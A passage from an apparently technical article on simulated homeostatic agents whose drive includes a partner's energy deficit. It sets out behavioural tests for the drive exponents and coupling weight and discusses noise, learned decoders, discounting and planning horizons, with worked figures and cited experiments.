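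Some apparent departures from the drive function are correct behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which body temperature moves away from its set point while the immune system fights an infection. This raises the short-term error but lowers the long-run total. A single action that raises drive is therefore weak evidence of a fault. In a simulation, the designer knows how the body and the environment work, so they can often calculate the best policy and compare the agent's behaviour with it.

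### Four tests, in order

The tests are easiest to interpret if each trial ends after one choice and the agent was trained on such trials. Otherwise its choices also reflect the meals it expects later. In each test, the experimenter adjusts one option until the agent picks the two options equally often.

Start with certain choices between two needs, which reveal n and the need weights. Taking logarithms of the exchange rate between small amounts of food and water gives a straight line:

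log(exchange rate) = log(a_food/a_water) + (n − 1) log(d_food/d_water)

Suppose that when its food and water deficits are equal, the agent is indifferent between 0.01 units of food and 0.02 of water. The weight on food is then twice the weight on water. Now suppose that when the food deficit is twice the water deficit, the agent is indifferent between 0.01 units of food and about 0.08 of water. The exchange rate has risen from 2 to 8, so 2^(n−1) = 4 and n = 3. Doubling both deficits should leave the rate unchanged. If it doesn't, the drive isn't a power function, and the later tests need different formulas.

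Gambles come next, with every other need at its set point, because a second unmet need adds caution of its own. Offer an agent with a deficit d an even chance of 0 or d units, and find the certain meal c that it values equally. Setting (d − c)^p equal to half of d^p gives

p = ln 2 / ln(d/(d − c))

An agent with a deficit of 4 that settles for 1.17 units has p = 2. The first test gave n = 3, so m = n/p = 1.5.

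The third test shows where the partner enters the formula. The agent can reduce its partner's deficit from 3 to 2 by accepting a fixed penalty that uses up no food or energy. The experimenter finds the largest penalty the agent will accept at different levels of its own hunger. As the agent gets hungrier, that penalty stays the same if the drives are added, falls under a shared root with m above 1, and rises if the energy levels are blended with p above 1. A shared root with m below 1 could also produce a rise, but overfeeding the agent separates the two, because the agent's surplus offsets the partner's deficit only in a blend.

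An experiment on mice comes close to this test. Pozo, Milà-Guasch and colleagues (2023), in *Negative energy balance hinders prosocial helping behavior*, gave mice the chance to release a trapped cagemate. About 42 per cent of well-fed mice helped, and the reward of later social contact didn't explain it. Restricting food and artificially switching on neurons that promote hunger both weakened helping. By contrast, hunger barely changed how much people gave in the studies by Häusser and colleagues.

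The mouse result fits a shared root with m above 1, but it doesn't rule out added drives. Pozo and colleagues think helping took a lot of energy, and a hungry mouse with a curvature above 1 would give more weight to that energy whether its drives share a root or are added. The hungry mice may also have been busy looking for food.

In the last test, the agent chooses between eating a small amount of food and passing it to its partner. It is indifferent between the two at the threshold ratio, which depends on both w and p.

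### Separating the weight from the exponent

A threshold ratio of 2 fits w = 0.5 with p = 2, but it fits w = 0.25 with p = 3 and w = 0.125 with p = 4 equally well. More trials of the same kind won't help, because agents with these three settings make the same choice at every pair of deficits. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change how much the agent gives up for each unit the other receives.

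One way is to lose some of the food in passing. If a fraction f arrives, the partner's benefit shrinks by that factor, and the threshold ratio with added drives becomes

R_f = (w f)^(−1/(p−1))

| Weight and exponent | Nothing lost | Half lost | Nine-tenths lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, p = 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| w = 0.25, p = 3 | 2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| w = 0.125, p = 4 | 2 | 2.52 | 4.31 |

Dividing the ratio with losses by the ratio without them cancels the weight and leaves f^(−1/(p−1)). Solving for p and then w gives

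p = 1 + ln(1/f) / ln(R_f/R_1)

w = R_1^(−(p−1))

where R_1 is the ratio when nothing is lost. Heavy losses give a more precise answer. Suppose the true values are w = 0.25 and p = 3, and the experimenter misjudges R_f by 5 per cent in either direction. The estimate of w then falls anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30 if half the food is lost, but only from 0.23 to 0.26 if nine-tenths is lost. Andreoni and Miller used the same principle with people when they varied how much each token was worth to the other player.

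The exponent from feeding choices can be checked against the earlier tests. It should match the p from the gambles if the drives are added, or the n from the choices between food and water if the drives share a root.

A mismatch may mean that the agent applies different exponents to its own need and its partner's. The threshold ratio then changes with the agent's own deficit. Suppose w = 0.5 and the exponents are 2 for the agent's need and 3 for its partner's. When the agent's deficit is 1, it gives once its partner's deficit passes 1.15. When the agent's deficit is 4, it gives once its partner's passes 2.31, so the ratio is half as large. Repeating the feeding test at several levels of the agent's own hunger would show whether the ratio changes.

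Economists who study giving often assume that the two exponents are equal. *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Gauriot, Heger and Slonim, 2020) measured the error this assumption causes by simulating people who divide money with someone else. Each person put a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility, and each data set had 3,000 decisions. When utility was more curved for the person's own money (0.7) than for the other's (0.3), a model that assumed equal curvature overestimated the weight by 47.5 per cent. When the person's own curvature was 0.1, the same model underestimated the weight by 29.2 per cent. Converted to coupling weights, a true w of 1 would appear as about 2.8 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

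The bias disappeared when the model estimated both curvatures along with the weight. A later laboratory experiment, *Eliciting Preferences for Risk and Altruism* (2022), measured people's risk attitudes and altruism together and also found that the usual simplifying assumptions bias estimates of altruism.

In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had participants choose for others at a cost to themselves, and found that participants were, on average, more risk averse for others than for themselves. An experimenter should therefore run the gambles on the partner's food as well as the agent's own.

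### When the agent misreads its partner

So far the agent has known its partner's deficit exactly. Suppose instead that its drive uses an estimate, d + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has variance σ². With a squared drive, the average is

E[(d + ε)²] = d² + σ²

The noise adds a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's average preference between feeding its partner and eating. With a fourth-power drive and errors that are symmetric around zero,

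E[(d + ε)⁴] = d⁴ + 6σ²d² + E[ε⁴]

The middle term grows with the partner's deficit, so it inflates the reward for helping. For small amounts of food, it multiplies that reward by 1 + 3σ²/d². At σ = 1, the multiplier is 4 for a partner with a deficit of 1 and 1.12 for a partner with a deficit of 5, so the agent proportionally overreacts most to partners that need little. With w = 0.125 and p = 4, the threshold ratio should be 2 without noise. Noise lowers it to 1.51 when the agent's own deficit is 1, but only to 1.98 when that deficit is 5. An experimenter could mistake this change in the ratio for a sign of unequal exponents.

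A squared drive still has problems with noise. In the grid task, a meal for a Partner with a deficit of 0.5 lowers the Partner's squared deviation by 0.09. If the agent's estimates of the deficit before and after the meal have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated change in squared deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.13. This is larger than the actual change, so the agent would need many meals to learn that feeding helps.

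The added constant also changes if the agent can affect the noise. Moving to a spot where the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the estimated squared drive by 0.08 on average, almost as much as delivering the meal does. The agent could therefore earn reward by getting a clearer view of a hungry partner without feeding it.

Systematic errors in estimating the partner's deficit have the same effect as changing the weight. If the agent always estimates 70 per cent of the deficit, then with a squared drive w is in effect multiplied by 0.49. At w = 0.5, this raises the threshold ratio from 2 to about 4.1. Repeating the feeding test with the partner's true state in place of the estimate distinguishes such errors from a low coupling weight.

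### Reading need from expressions

Yoshida and Man tested agents that had to infer a partner's state. Both agents use the same fixed, randomly generated network to turn their energy level into an outward expression of five numbers. The Possessor trains a decoder to recover its own energy level from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its Partner's expression. The coupling term is half the square of the decoded energy level.

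Agents in the cognitive and full conditions also observed either the Partner's raw expression or its decoded energy level. For comparison, some agents kept an untrained decoder with random settings. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the grid task, averaged over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
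| Trained, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded state | 342 ± 36 | – | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded state | 295 ± 26 | – | 1,182 ± 791 |

The affective agents do not observe the Partner, so they have one result for each type of decoder. Training more than doubled survival in the full condition. In the affective condition, the intervals overlap widely, so the benefit is less certain.

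Coupled pairs with untrained, random decoders lasted three to five times as long as pairs without coupling. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and leave it unexplained. They suggest that it may have to do with energy being a continuous variable, since untrained decoders brought no such benefit in the food-sharing task.

Some random decoders may work by luck. The agent only needs an output whose square gets smaller when the Partner eats, even if the estimate is inaccurate. Such a decoder rewards feeding the Partner, but if the square grows instead, the agent is rewarded for starving it. Some runs would then last a long time and others would fail early. The wide intervals fit this explanation, because they imply a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps between runs, more than the average survival time. But lucky decoders should sometimes have helped in the food-sharing task too, so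 luck can't be the whole explanation. Comparing each run's survival with how its decoder's squared output changes when the Partner eats would test the idea.

Even the trained decoders had an advantage that a real robot might lack, because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way. A Possessor that keeps itself fed also gives its decoder few examples of severe hunger, the state the decoder most needs to recognise in the Partner.

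### When food takes several steps to deliver

An agent with the right drive function and an accurate view of its partner may still refuse to help because the benefit comes too late. Suppose it holds a small amount of food, with w = 0.5 and p = 2. It can eat now, or walk four steps and give the food to its partner on the fifth. With a discount factor of gamma, the delay multiplies the value of helping by gamma^4, and the threshold ratio becomes 1/(w gamma^4).

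A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and adds up the drive at each step has a similar bias. If it looks ten steps ahead, eating lowers its own drive for all ten, while passing the food lowers its partner's drive for only the last six.

| How the agent treats the future | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 2.08 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 3.05 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 32 |
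| Plans 50 steps ahead | 2.17 |
| Plans 10 steps ahead | 3.33 |
| Plans 5 steps ahead | 10 |
| Plans 4 steps ahead | Never gives |

These figures don't account for changes in either body during the walk or the chance to fetch more food. Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, so the short walk in their grid barely changes the ratio. With a partner 100 steps away, the same discount factor would raise it to about 5.5.

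The agent that plans four steps ahead eats at any coupling weight, so an observer could easily mistake it for an agent with no coupling. Sanyal's controller plans ten steps ahead and delivers the food at step 9, so its first plan only just reaches the delivery. In the one-step task, the agent switches to helping at a coupling weight of 0.91, but in the corridor it helps at 0.25. Sanyal attributes this difference to the layout, the planning horizon and the metabolic load.

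Carrying food farther therefore has the same effect as losing some of it. At a discount factor of 0.9, six or seven extra steps lower the food's value to the partner by about half. An experimenter who uses losses to separate w from p has to keep the distance fixed. If the discount factor is known, varying the distance can separate them instead. But an agent might discount its partner's future differently from its own. Agranov and colleagues found that people were more impatient when choosing for others.

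### Signs of a badly chosen function

Recording the recipient's energy level at every meal makes overfeeding easy to spot. If the agent keeps eating past its set point while its partner is hungry, the formula probably blends their energy levels. If the agent overfeeds its partner, it may not be able to tell when the partner is full. In that case, showing it the partner's true state should stop the overfeeding. If the overfeeding continues, the drive may not penalise a surplus.

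To detect self-neglect, the designer should track the agent's lowest energy level as well as its final one, since an agent can come close to death and recover before the episode ends. Sanyal uses both levels to measure how helping affects the helper's energy. Too high a coupling weight can cause self-neglect, as can summing over many partners. If an agent stops eating when it can't help its partner, that suggests a shared root with m above 1.

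The designer should also make the partner hungrier in stages, up to the survival limit, while keeping the agent's hunger fixed. If the agent helps a mildly hungry partner but stops as the need becomes severe, the curvature may be below 1 or the drive may flatten near the limit. A decoder trained without examples of severe hunger can produce the same result. If the agent never helps, the switching point set by the threshold ratio may be beyond the partner's survival limit, or the delivery may be outside the planning horizon.

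Switching back and forth between needs is normal when n is above 1 and food and water are close together, but it can be fatal when they are far apart. Suppose the walk between them takes 10 steps, each bite or sip restores 0.2 units, and each need grows by 0.01 per step. An agent that always goes to its larger need may make the walk, take one bite and turn back. In those 11 steps it gains 0.2 units and loses 0.22 across both needs, so it slowly starves with plenty of food and water available. If it took 10 bites or sips per visit, it would gain 2 units and lose 0.4. Lowering n to 1 would stop the alternation but would also remove the priority for the larger need. A longer planning horizon lets the agent account for the walk and keep that priority.
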